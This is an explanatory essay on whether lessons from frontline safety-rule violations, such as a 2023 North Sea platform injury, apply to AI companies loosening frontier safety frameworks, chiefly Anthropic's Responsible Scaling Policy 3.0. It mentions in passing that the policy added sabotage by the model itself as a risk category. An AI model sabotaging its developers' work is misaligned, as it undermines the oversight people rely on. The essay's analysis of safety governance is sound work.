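# Do lessons about frontline rule-breaking apply to companies that loosen their AI safety commitments?

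## What is being compared?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents promising to test those models for severe risks and to strengthen their protections when the results warrant it. They sometimes revise these documents in ways that weaken or remove a promise. One defence of such revisions borrows from safety science, the study of how accidents happen in places like oil platforms, railways and power stations. Researchers have found that workers often bend rules they cannot follow under pressure, and that fixing the rule tends to do more good than punishing the worker. By this reasoning, the same should be true of an AI company whose safety promise turned out to be unworkable.

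One case of frontline rule-breaking took place on 22 April 2023 on Statfjord B, a North Sea oil platform that Equinor operates. A crew was preparing to take a steel cap off a new production pipe. Before opening such a pipe, the crew has to isolate it, which means cutting it off from every source of pressure and then proving that no pressure remains. Equinor's procedure required that proof at two points close to the work. The crew opened one valve, heard and felt nothing, and went ahead. But a part built into the valve blocked any outflow, so the check could not show whether the pipe was still under pressure. When a mechanic knocked the last piece of the clamp loose, the pressure threw the 34-kilogram cap about a metre and a half into the air, and it broke the mechanic's nose and jaw on the way down. Time constraints may have contributed to the crew checking only one point, according to *Investigation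 of an incident with personal injury and gas leak* (2024) by Havtil, the Norwegian offshore regulator.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for handling catastrophic risks. Earlier versions had committed the company to stricter safeguards at each higher level of model ability. In the new version Anthropic turned the most ambitious safeguards into a recommendation to the whole industry and listed separately what it plans to do regardless of its rivals. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the stronger measures in the older text "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". No accident prompted the change, and the new text was public from the day it was published.

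### Procedures and violations

A safety procedure is a written set of steps for doing a dangerous job without harm. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) describes procedures as the last line of defence, used when a company has no more ways to remove the danger by design or hardware. The paper is about North Sea oil workers and dates from a 1998 conference.

A frontline violation is a deliberate departure from a safety rule by the person doing the work, without intent to cause harm. It differs from sabotage, which is meant to cause harm, and from ordinary error, which is not deliberate. Hudson and colleagues sort errors into slips (pressing the wrong one of two similar buttons), lapses (forgetting to put a gasket back) and mistakes (misreading a set of alarms and confidently carrying out the wrong plan).

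It's not clear that the Statfjord crew committed a violation. It was one if they knew they needed a second check and dropped it to save time, but a lapse if they forgot it. Havtil does not call the omission deliberate, and several people its investigators interviewed had never heard of the new type of valve, which suggests that at least part of what happened was honest error. The analogy depends on the textbook case, in which a crew knowingly skips an isolation step to finish on schedule, but real accidents are often less clear.

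A frontline violation is a routine violation when it becomes so common that the work group treats it as the normal way to do the job. If checking at a single point had been the habit on Statfjord B, a newcomer would have learned it from colleagues as normal practice and might never have felt they were breaking a rule.

Management scholars use a wider term, "rule breaking", which *Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review of the research, defines as the "intentional violation of an explicit organizationally defined policy or regulation". This definition covers an executive who ignores a current policy as well as a mechanic who does. It doesn't cover an executive who first changes the policy and then acts on the new version, and this difference causes most of the trouble with comparing frontline rule-breaking to companies loosening their AI safety commitments.

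### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Most frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI has two tiers. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

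An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a safeguard. If a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to the evaluation group METR, the researchers Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, and the UK government, among others. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through the example of a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Training that model to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough, because anyone who obtained its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) could undo the training. The safeguards therefore have to cover theft and open release as well as misuse by ordinary customers.

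Anthropic has carried out at least one such commitment. In May 2025 it switched on the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include software that screens users' questions and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. It did this as a precaution because it could not tell from its tests whether its models had reached the threshold that requires these safeguards.

A framework also needs to specify what the company will do if the model can do X before Y is ready. Often the plan is to halt release or development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks contained conditions for halting release, and eight, including Anthropic's, contained conditions for halting development. All twelve had provisions for updating the text.

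Twelve companies is a little over half of those that promised to publish a framework. Sixteen made the promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that have not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as still mostly voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. These rules increase the consequences of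 ignoring a framework, but each company still drafts its own thresholds.

### The argument from analogy

Set out in steps, the argument that a company deserves the same treatment as the crew looks like this:

1. Workers bend rules that they cannot follow.
2. The remedy is to repair the rule, not to blame the person.
3. Some AI safety commitments proved impossible to follow.
4. So companies should repair those commitments, and others should not blame them for doing it.

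Fieldwork supports the claims about workers. Hudson and colleagues studied 182 operators and supervisors in the North Sea and found that the expectation of having to bend the rules predicted violations well, while the threat of punishment did not. Their advice goes beyond fixing rules to include better planning of the work and supervisors who coach. Not everyone who works on the problem blames the rules. Scott Templeton, an inspector at the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that most British operators have broadly sound isolation procedures and that the trouble is "people are not following them". But the HSE notice that quotes him, *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk*, also lists plant drawings that do not match the plant and step-by-step instructions that are vague or absent, which suggests that some of the rules are faulty too. *Rule Breaking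 in Organizations* warns managers against any universal response because what works, from punishment to compassion, probably depends on the kind of rule breaking.

The phrase "cannot follow" also needs some care. In the Statfjord accident, there was one requirement that staff could not meet as it stood. The platform's permit software accepted only isolation plans with the status "active", and the plan for the new pipe had a different status. The person applying for the permit asked the operations department what to use, then attached the one active plan for that location, which belonged to a finished job. Nobody opened that plan at the review and approval meetings on the two days before the accident.

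Most rules that people describe as impossible can be followed. The crew could have opened a second bleed point, and HSE's inspectors found operators going ahead with complicated isolations when they could have waited for a shutdown. But workers usually cannot follow the rule and also finish the job with the time and people they have.

The claim about AI commitments has the same structure. A company can nearly always keep an if-then commitment by not building the model, or not releasing it. Anthropic doubted that a single company could put the strongest safeguards in place by itself. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, according to which the highest level of security, aimed at the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". That is decent evidence of difficulty, but "proved impossible" overstates the case. Anthropic wrote "might prove", about levels it had not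 reached, and reported that the level it had reached was feasible at reasonable cost. A fairer premise is that the company expected to be unable to keep the commitment while continuing to build.

An advocate of the company might say that this correction shouldn't be taken too far, and the safety literature supports that view. Hudson and colleagues urge managers to ask workers which rules they expect to break and to fix the causes before anything goes wrong. A company that revises an unworkable commitment ahead of time is doing what they recommend.

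The objection is that "repair" is the wrong word for what the executive does. The mechanic did not write the two-point rule and could not amend it, whereas the executive wrote the commitment and announced it so that other people could rely on it. Its only use was to bind the company when keeping it became expensive. An executive who withdraws it for that reason is releasing the company from its own promise, which only the people who received the promise have the right to do.

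Anthropic's own account gives this some support, because one hope it lists for the original policy is that it would compel the company to treat safeguards as requirements for launching new models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses the leading developers, describes the industry's frameworks as having "weak teeth" and recommends that Anthropic reverse a change made in version 3.0 of the policy.

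On the other hand, Anthropic says it always planned the policy as a "living document", and METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards. So readers of the first version had some notice that the text would change, but it is much less clear that they had notice that a commitment could become a recommendation.

"Loosening" means any revision that weakens, narrows or removes a commitment in a safety framework, whether or not the change was justified. The term covers both revisions that fix a flawed commitment and those that only free the company from an obligation.

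### When a difference matters

Oil platforms and AI companies differ in many ways, but most of these differences don't affect the comparison. For example, it doesn't matter that Statfjord B stands in 145 metres of water and Anthropic doesn't. An analogy fails only where a difference removes the reason the lesson worked. Testing a lesson therefore means stating it, explaining why it worked for operators, and checking whether that reason still holds for executives.

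"Repair the rule without blame" combines two lessons that rest on different reasons. Repair works because the people who use a rule learn where it fails, and somebody with authority over it can act on what they learned. Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, contrast an older view, in which rules are fixed limits that managers impose on operators, with a newer one, in which operators are experts and much of their skill lies in adapting rules to circumstances. Withholding blame works for other reasons. Hudson and colleagues trace violations mostly to causes outside the individual, in poor planning and unimproved procedures, and they note that getting people to report violations requires a culture free of blame. A difference between frontline workers and AI companies could therefore remove the case for withholding blame without affecting the case for repair.

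Four differences look large enough to test.

One is who deviates. Offshore, the person who departs from the rule and the person who can change it are normally different people, and HSE wants that separation kept: a technically competent person, independent of operations and typically onshore, must approve any variation from an isolation standard. In an AI company the executives who want relief from a commitment may be the same people who can rewrite it. (Offshore companies are not innocent here. HSE found some whose own tools for choosing an isolation method specified less than the national guidance requires.)

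Incentives also differ. Production pressure is the push to deliver output, speed or savings that competes with safety. On Statfjord B it came from outside the crew: staff had been working extended stays to cover absences, and a strike that ended two days before the accident had left a backlog of postponed jobs. Executives also face pressure from rivals and investors, but they create much of the pressure themselves and gain when the company ships a product. If blaming operators is pointless because the causes are beyond their control, the same argument covers executives only to the extent that the causes are beyond theirs.

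The two cases also differ in visibility. A skipped pressure check may leave no trace until a pipe bursts, so managers who want to hear about such lapses have to make it safe to speak. A new version of a safety framework is public from the start, so a promise of no blame may bring out less hidden information. But publication doesn't guarantee that outsiders can tell what a company has done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was hard to determine whether companies had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent.

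The last difference is in the stakes. The mechanic who loosened the clamp was the one the cap hit, and workers who share the danger have their own reason not to bend a rule too far. An executive who weakens a safeguard against biological weapons faces no more risk than anyone else, and most of the people exposed have no part in the decision. Offshore regulators can also learn from accidents that fall short of the worst case. Havtil carried out a full investigation after the cap broke the mechanic's jaw, and judged that the cap could have killed someone had it struck differently. The harms that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent may be too large for anyone to learn from afterward.

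## Why do frontline workers bend safety rules?

The analogy with AI companies starts from the claim that workers bend rules they cannot follow, which field research supports for some violations. But workers also bend rules because they trust their own skill or because their colleagues already do it, and a better-written rule may not change either reason.

### Five kinds of violation

Hudson and colleagues sort violations into five kinds. One is the unintentional violation, in which someone breaks a rule without knowing or understanding it. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason lists reasons petrochemical workers gave for not following formal procedures, including that people did not know the procedure existed. People in that position do not choose to break a rule, and Hudson and colleagues accept that "violation" does not strictly fit.

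Routine violations, which a work group treats as the normal way to do the job, are usually undramatic. Iszatt-White (2007), in *Catching them at it*, followed road-maintenance crews at a British infrastructure company. The company required its electricians to work in pairs, one up in a basket and the other on the ground looking out for the colleague and the public. One of its health and safety advisers suspected that the second person was sitting in the vehicle with a newspaper and occasionally asking if everything was OK.

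A situational violation happens when conditions at the workplace make it hard to do the job within the rules. Reason's example comes from British Rail, which forbade shunters (the workers who couple wagons together) to stand between wagons while an engine pushed them together. Some couplings were too short to reach unless the impact had just squeezed the buffers together, so the only immediate way to join those wagons was to be standing in the gap when they met. In British Rail's last years, buffers trapped and killed shunters every year.

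People commit optimising violations to make a job more interesting or to show their skill. Reason describes mariners who relieve a dull voyage by sailing too close to an oncoming ship to show off their ship-handling, which he says has contributed to several collisions. Exceptional violations are rare and tend to occur in emergencies. In Reason's example, two people are inspecting an oil pipeline when one jumps into the inspection pit and is overcome by hydrogen sulphide. His colleague has been trained to radio for help and stay out, but he jumps in to save his friend and is overcome too. Reason says this has happened a number of times.

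Reason argues that people often commit a situational violation at first because they see no other way to get the job done, then notice that it is also easier, and eventually do it out of habit. After an accident, companies usually amend the procedure to forbid whatever action contributed to it, so workers are permitted fewer actions each year. The actions they need to finish on time and within budget may stay the same, so some jobs eventually require something the rules forbid.

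In the defence of AI companies, a loosened commitment is like a situational violation, where the conditions are at fault rather than the person. Other kinds of violation fit this defence much less well. An optimising violation, for instance, gives no one a reason to rewrite the rule.

### What predicted violations in the North Sea

Hudson and colleagues tested a model of which workers bend rules, and why, on the 182 offshore operators and supervisors. In this model, people act on plans, which depend on what the job demands, what they intend to do, what they expect to have to do, and which shortcuts they can see.

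Some people in such a group violate often and others hardly ever, and "variance" is the statistician's measure of that spread. Four factors together explained 64% of it:

- expecting to have to bend the rules to get the work done;
- "powerfulness", the feeling of having enough ability and experience to do the job without slavishly following procedures;
- seeing opportunities for short cuts or for doing things better;
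- poor planning, which leaves people solving problems as they arise.

Most predictions of behaviour manage only 20 to 30%, according to Hudson and colleagues, so this is a strong result if it holds up.

The researchers also tested a rival model, in which people are lazy and break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them. On its own, this model explained 20%. Adding its factors to the other four raised the total only from 62% to 67% (the paper also gives the starting figure as 64%), so about three-quarters of what the punishment model could explain overlapped with the four factors. This overlap does not show that supervision has no effect. Supervisors who watch the work closely may also plan it better, in which case the data cannot separate the two effects.

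Good intentions, close supervision and the threat of punishment all predicted violations poorly. Hudson and colleagues say this is because the Shell companies they studied had already solved these problems, so further effort there would gain little. (One of the researchers worked for Shell, so this is partly the company's view of itself.) If nearly everyone means well and has a supervisor, neither fact can explain why some people break more rules than others. This doesn't show that punishment is ineffective, and a workplace with little supervision and no penalties might produce quite different results. AI companies have only recently begun to face legal penalties for departing from their own frameworks, and the North Sea study cannot show how much difference those penalties will make.

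Accounts of the expectation factor differ. Hudson and colleagues describe it as the expectation that getting the work done will mean bending the rules, which sounds like a judgement about the job. Reason, describing the same study, defines it as a person's estimate of how likely they are to behave in a certain way, such as breaking a rule. On his definition, the researchers came close to asking people whether they would break rules and finding that those who said yes were the ones who did. That result could give a manager early warning, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. Someone who has broken a rule for years will expect to break it again, so the habit may produce the expectation rather than the reverse.

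In a separate 1995 offshore study, two of the same researchers looked at whether people had broken rules and how they felt about doing so. They called people who disliked breaking rules "sheep" and those who didn't mind "wolves". A person's "clothing" was how they looked from outside, which depended on whether they had recently broken rules.

| | Had not recently broken rules | Had recently broken rules |
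|---|---|---|
| Disliked breaking rules | 22.5% (sheep in sheep's clothing) | 14.1% (sheep in wolves' clothing) |
| Did not mind breaking rules | 33.8% (wolves in sheep's clothing) | 29.6% (plain wolves) |

The largest group had kept the rules so far but would have had no great problem breaking them. If the classification is sound, a clean record is weak evidence of what someone will do when the pressure rises. Hudson and colleagues do not give the sample size, but 16, 24, 10 and 21 people out of 71 would produce exactly these shares, so it may have been small.

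They think a company needs both sheep, who will shut a job down when they should, and wolves, who will spot an opportunity. They also say that probably all managers are wolves, "or won't admit to anything else", and that managers and supervisors probably have the strongest sense of powerfulness. They offer no data for either claim. But if they are right, willingness to bend rules probably increases with seniority, and a study of operators would underestimate it in executives.

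### Do people break the rules they think are bad?

Hudson and colleagues found that workers' opinions of their procedures were a poor predictor of violations, and that favorable opinions were as misleading as critical ones. This suggests that bad rules don't cause most violations, because if they did, workers' complaints should show where the problems are.

They suggest three reasons. People who commit routine violations may have stopped noticing that they are breaking anything, so they have no complaints. In unusual situations, people judge a procedure by remembering when they last broke it, whatever its quality. And procedures in the North Sea were generally good by then, so opinions reflected the person more than the rule. This last reason limits the finding, since opinions might predict violations better where some procedures are good and others are terrible.

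The rules look worse in the nuclear industry, where Reason reports that nearly 70% of human performance problems came from bad procedures. This broad category includes procedures that were wrong, unworkable, out of date, impossible to find or never written, as well as cases where following a procedure caused harm. Hudson and colleagues cite American nuclear studies in which most procedural problems came from people following incorrect procedures. In one typical example, the instruction for testing a valve was "Open and close the valve". The writer meant staff to leave the valve open, as they had found it, but they often left it closed.

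At a large petrochemical plant in north-west England, a survey of 4,000 people found that use of procedures was 80% for jobs critical to safety or quality, but only 30% said they used them when solving problems and 10% when doing maintenance. More than half of the operators and 51% of managers used "black books", private notes on how to do the job that workers passed on to newcomers. Some workers said the job would not get done if they followed the procedure to the letter, while others said they preferred to rely on their own skill and experience.

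Bad rules are common, but a person's complaint that a rule is unworkable is weak evidence that it is. The same caution seems right when a company calls its own safety commitment unworkable. Knowing whether anyone tried to comply, and what stopped them, would be more informative.

### Time pressure and other recurring causes

Production pressure is the cause most relevant to the analogy, and many workers cite it. In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, staff said they violated procedures when the workload was high or they felt short of time, and that management supported efficiency. One dispenser described not measuring the water accurately when making up antibiotics. Some said that, on reflection, they would have acted differently under less pressure. But people explaining their own rule-breaking have an obvious reason to blame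 something other than themselves.

Statistical studies have not settled whether work pressure leads workers to break safety rules. *Structural model of factors contributing to the motivational problem of taking shortcuts*, a study of construction sites in Saudi Arabia, notes an association between time pressure and safety violations but calls the subject "controversial and much-disputed". *Analyzing the impact of psychological capital and work pressure* cites research linking heavier demands, through stress, to routine violations, but describes the results on work pressure as inconsistent.

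It is hard to establish why frontline workers bend safety rules, partly because much of the research on violations relies on people's reports of their own behaviour. In *Needlestick and sharps Injuries among dental practitioners*, dentists who treated more than 12 patients a day had 3.5 times the odds of an injury from a needle or other sharp instrument, but how closely dentists said they followed safety procedures did not predict who got hurt. The researchers suggest that time pressure may reduce adherence, or that dentists' reports may not match what they do when they are busy. A survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

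Colleagues' influence is another recurring cause. In construction crews, workers who saw more violations by their co-workers were more prone to commit them, according to *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, though workers who break rules may also be quicker to notice, or to claim, that others do the same. The task and the setting matter as well. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a study of how staff gave out medicines at two highly regarded children's hospitals. Reported violations were similar at the two hospitals but differed between wards and between steps of the process, such as checking a patient's identity, and staff were more likely to report violations in emergencies. This pattern is hard to explain by a few bad workers or one badly run hospital.

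*Rule Breaking in Organizations*, a review by Michael Gill of Oxford's business school, draws on 254 publications from across the social sciences. Gill sorts explanations for rule breaking into four types, based on whether people's reasons are constructive or destructive and whether the decision comes from the person or from the people around them. Self-interested rule breakers choose to benefit themselves, while pro-social ones choose to help others. Gill calls rule breaking "corrupted" when others have drawn the person into it for the worse, and "edified" when they have done so for the better. Managers often assume selfishness and respond with punishment, which he says is often ineffective. But he warns that the line between constructive and destructive is subjective, so the person who breaks a rule and someone watching may classify the same act differently.

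That warning matters for the analogy because the comparison with frontline workers assumes pro-social rule breaking, such as a mechanic bending a rule to get the job done. A company that loosens a commitment will probably describe its motives as pro-social too, but its critics will not.

### Rules as limits and rules as guidance

Hale and Borys contrast two views of safety rules, and the dispute about blame depends on which is right. In one, rules are fixed limits, and a violation is bad behaviour to suppress. In the other, rules are guidance that skilled workers adapt, and a violation may be a sign of competence, since no rule can cover every situation.

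Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, concludes that safety comes from people being good at judging when and how to adapt a procedure, and when not to. Safety would come from compliance if procedures were the best-thought-out way to do a job and following them only meant recognising the situation and doing what the rule says, but Dekker thinks this leaves out most of what skilled people do. For example, airline pilots run through a checklist before landing. Its items are mostly mechanical, such as lowering the landing gear, and a computer could technically do them all. But approaches differ in their timing and workload, so someone has to judge when each step fits.

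In aircraft maintenance, the two views can exist in one company. A supervisor takes a mechanic's signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite missing tools or a half-hour turnaround. As long as the planes fly safely, the supervisor has no reason to check whether the mechanic followed the procedure. Dekker notes that the mechanics who adapt most are often those managers value for their output.

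Adapting can go wrong too, which puts people in what Dekker calls a double bind. They may cause an accident and be blamed for inflexibility if they stick to a rule when the situation calls for something else, or for breaking the rule if they adapt without knowing enough. In 1998 the crew of a passenger jet smelled burning and then reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and suggested dumping fuel early so that the plane would be light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast and insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread, and the plane crashed into the sea near Halifax, Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

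Dekker points out that the crew in that story did not know how badly the fire had damaged the plane or how much time they had, so the story does not prove that the captain should have dropped the checklist. In the 1988 disaster on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, most of those who followed the emergency procedure and gathered in the accommodation block died, and many of the survivors had disobeyed it. But those who disobeyed could not have known beforehand that the procedure would send people into the path of the fireball.

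Dekker argues that threats of punishment make the bind worse, because people then want more evidence before they depart from a rule and may not have time to collect it. Just culture, the attempt to decide fairly which conduct deserves blame, faces the same problem. Dekker advises organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people to judge when to adapt, though he admits it is still unclear how to train them. The bind is worst for someone who has to act within minutes on poor information, unlike a person who spends months revising a written policy.

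Hale and Borys try to combine what is useful in both views. They want the people who follow a rule to help write it and to keep it up to date by talking regularly with their supervisors and, through them, with technical, safety and legal experts. Hale, Borys and Adams describe the resulting cycle in *Safety regulation*. Managers watch how people use a rule and ask whether any departure came from the rule or the person. They enforce good rules and redesign or scrap bad ones. Even this sympathetic account of adaptation therefore includes enforcement, and somebody has to decide which rules are good before anyone changes them. Hale and Borys put their approach forward as a proposal for testing in the field.

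### Who the research covers

Much of the evidence comes from accidents. Dekker warns that this is misleading, because work that ends safely may involve just as many departures from procedure. Investigators who look only at disasters will find violations before each one and may wrongly conclude that the violations caused it. Fisher and Chung (2025) similarly complain in *The eyes and ears of the railway* that much of the earlier research studies failures of safety culture and neglects the less visible practices behind good safety records.

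Watching ordinary work avoids that problem, but workers behave differently around an observer. The road crews apologised to Iszatt-White for swearing in front of her, and she suspected that people sometimes told her what they thought the setting required. She also had to build enough trust for workers to tell her about violations she would not have seen or recognised by watching.

The research also focuses on workplace rules and frontline workers. Hale and Borys reviewed work since 1986 on safety rules at the workplace level. With Adams, they later extended their framework to government regulation of companies, which they believe works in a similar way. They add that managers are as likely as operators to break rules, which would support comparing mechanics with executives. But they cite only one study for this, on how small and medium-sized firms document learning, and it is weak evidence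 about executives' decisions at large companies.

Reviews of drift cover a different process, in which practice moves away from the written standard even if the standard stays the same. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2022), for example, review how people in high-risk industries gradually come to accept departures from a standard.

Gill's review covers only individuals who intentionally break their organisation's formal rules. He left out accidental breaches and breaches of rules that nobody enforces, so some routine violations may fall outside his definition if managers have stopped enforcing the rule. An executive's change to the policy itself also falls outside it. Neither Gill nor Hale and Borys studied an organisation that rewrites its own public commitments.

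## What have AI companies loosened, and what reasons did they give?

AI companies have rewritten their public commitments several times since 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known commitment, to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and explained why at length. Other developers loosened their frameworks with much less explanation, and some tightened other commitments at the same time.

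### What Anthropic had committed to

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called each set of required safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Under the policy, the company would pause development and release if it could not put the right safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability.

Anthropic's promise looked like a unilateral pause commitment, meaning that the company would stop whatever its rivals did, but it came with an exception. Williams and Freund trace the history of this exception in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the second version set a much lower bar. Anthropic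 might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

The commitment was also vaguest at the levels where keeping it would have required the most sacrifice. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill in the details once it knew more about models at those levels. Its promise to stop work if it failed to meet its standards therefore included standards it had not yet written.

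Few readers seem to have noticed the exception. Williams and Freund say many people took the pause commitment as binding and Anthropic did not correct them, so some now accuse the company of making the commitment look firmer than it was.

### What version 3.0 changed

Williams and Freund compared the old text with the new one. These are the main things that Anthropic loosened or redrew:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
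|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the exception for rivals applies | No general commitment to pause |
| Protecting model weights from theft by states | Required at higher levels of ability | Recommended to the whole industry |
| How far ahead the policy sets safeguards | Two levels beyond current models | One level |
| Models that can do AI research | A lower threshold (doing all the work of an entry-level researcher) and a higher one (dramatically speeding up progress) | One threshold: packing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
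| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | Radiological and nuclear dropped; sabotage by the model itself added |

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could replace an entry-level researcher, explaining how it had brought the risks down to an acceptable level. The new research threshold is roughly the higher one from the old policy, so a model could now pass the lower one without triggering anything. Even at the new threshold, Anthropic no longer requires an affirmative case, though it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" there. The company gave no explanation for dropping radiological and nuclear risks. Williams and Freund guess that it no longer considers them likely to cause a catastrophe.

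Anthropic loosened only what it had promised for the future and did not lower any protection already in place. It committed to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, and to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if those are more effective and cost about the same.

The exception for rivals had already made the stronger safeguards conditional, so version 3.0 mostly changed the starting point. Before, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. Even if the conditions look alike on paper, Anthropic now needs a reason to raise its standards, whereas before it had to justify lowering them.

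Anthropic added two kinds of document. One is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. The goals include keeping central records of all critical development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble, and doing "moonshot" research into information security. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and says it will publicly grade its own progress.

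The other is the Risk Report, due every three to six months. It must explain what Anthropic's models can do, how they might cause harm, which protections are active and how much risk remains. It must also describe any gap between Anthropic's own measures and those it recommends to the industry. Reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it decides they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little risk it adds to what others already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

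According to Williams and Freund, external review of these reports is compulsory only when both the model can do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security, and Anthropic judges that it has cut a significant amount from the public report. Anthropic acknowledged that its models at the time did not require such a review, and said it was already running pilots.

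### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the risk of catastrophe depends on every leading developer, so one company's restraint achieves little. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research". This argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, and that it does more good as a leading developer than it would by stopping. Both assumptions may be true, but the company has an obvious interest in believing them.

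The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a new policy, because the second version already let the company lower its safeguards if rivals were less careful. Anthropic separately gave an account of why the old policy, even with that exception, had not worked as intended.

Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear warning. The company would put its own safeguards in place, then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, yet the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that more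 powerful models are out by the time they finish. Anthropic protected its own models as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking everyone else to stop. Meanwhile, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness and growth.

Uncertainty about whether a model is safe may also be a reason to slow down, and the original policy put the burden of proof roughly on showing safety. Anthropic argues that pausing on uncertain evidence would not lead other developers to pause too. It does not claim that uncertainty makes its models safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks that other developers would gain from such a pause and that Anthropic would look alarmist.

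A second reason Anthropic gave is that the higher safeguards were out of reach. The RAND passage it cites is about SL5, the top of RAND's scale for protecting model weights. But Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 also turned SL4, one level down, into a recommendation, and the difficulty of reaching SL5 does not settle whether SL4 is feasible. Karnofsky's argument covers both levels because it is about time. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to secure the weights against state-backed thieves by then without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down to a similar extent.

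Anthropic had never properly defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, so it could have quietly defined them in a way that made compliance easy. It says it considered this and decided it would go against the spirit of the policy. That counts in the company's favour, because outsiders would have found undemanding definitions much harder to criticise than an open retreat.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration could force a pause. Karnofsky has said he felt this pressure, though he does not believe it led to unreasonable decisions.

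The last argument is that the policy is a "living document." Karnofsky saw the 2023 text as a first attempt, and says he would have argued for a much less ambitious one if he had known how hard it would be to revise. He now believes binding commitments about a fast-moving technology are harder to get right than he had thought, and that a badly chosen one can draw staff away from more useful safety work. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening. He also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

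Hale and Borys also want people to improve a rule as they learn from using it, but they expect workers and managers to discuss the change. At Anthropic, the people proposing the revision worked for the company the rule constrained, so judging the revision on its merits fell largely to outsiders.

### What critics and sympathisers said

Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment but invoke the exception instead of pausing, which would tempt it to claim its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, say why, and add other measures. They prefer the last option because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company won't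 follow.

That conclusion depends on the prediction that Anthropic would not have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, which is one reason they mind the change less than others do. But they point out that the commitment made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and that a real pause would have been a credible warning. They do not expect the same effect from a Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable but justifies release anyway. Even a commitment that a company would probably break can make it hesitate, and the three options do not account for this.

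They also argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation than it has. They say it could have made more promises that do not depend on what rivals do, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to cut from its reports.

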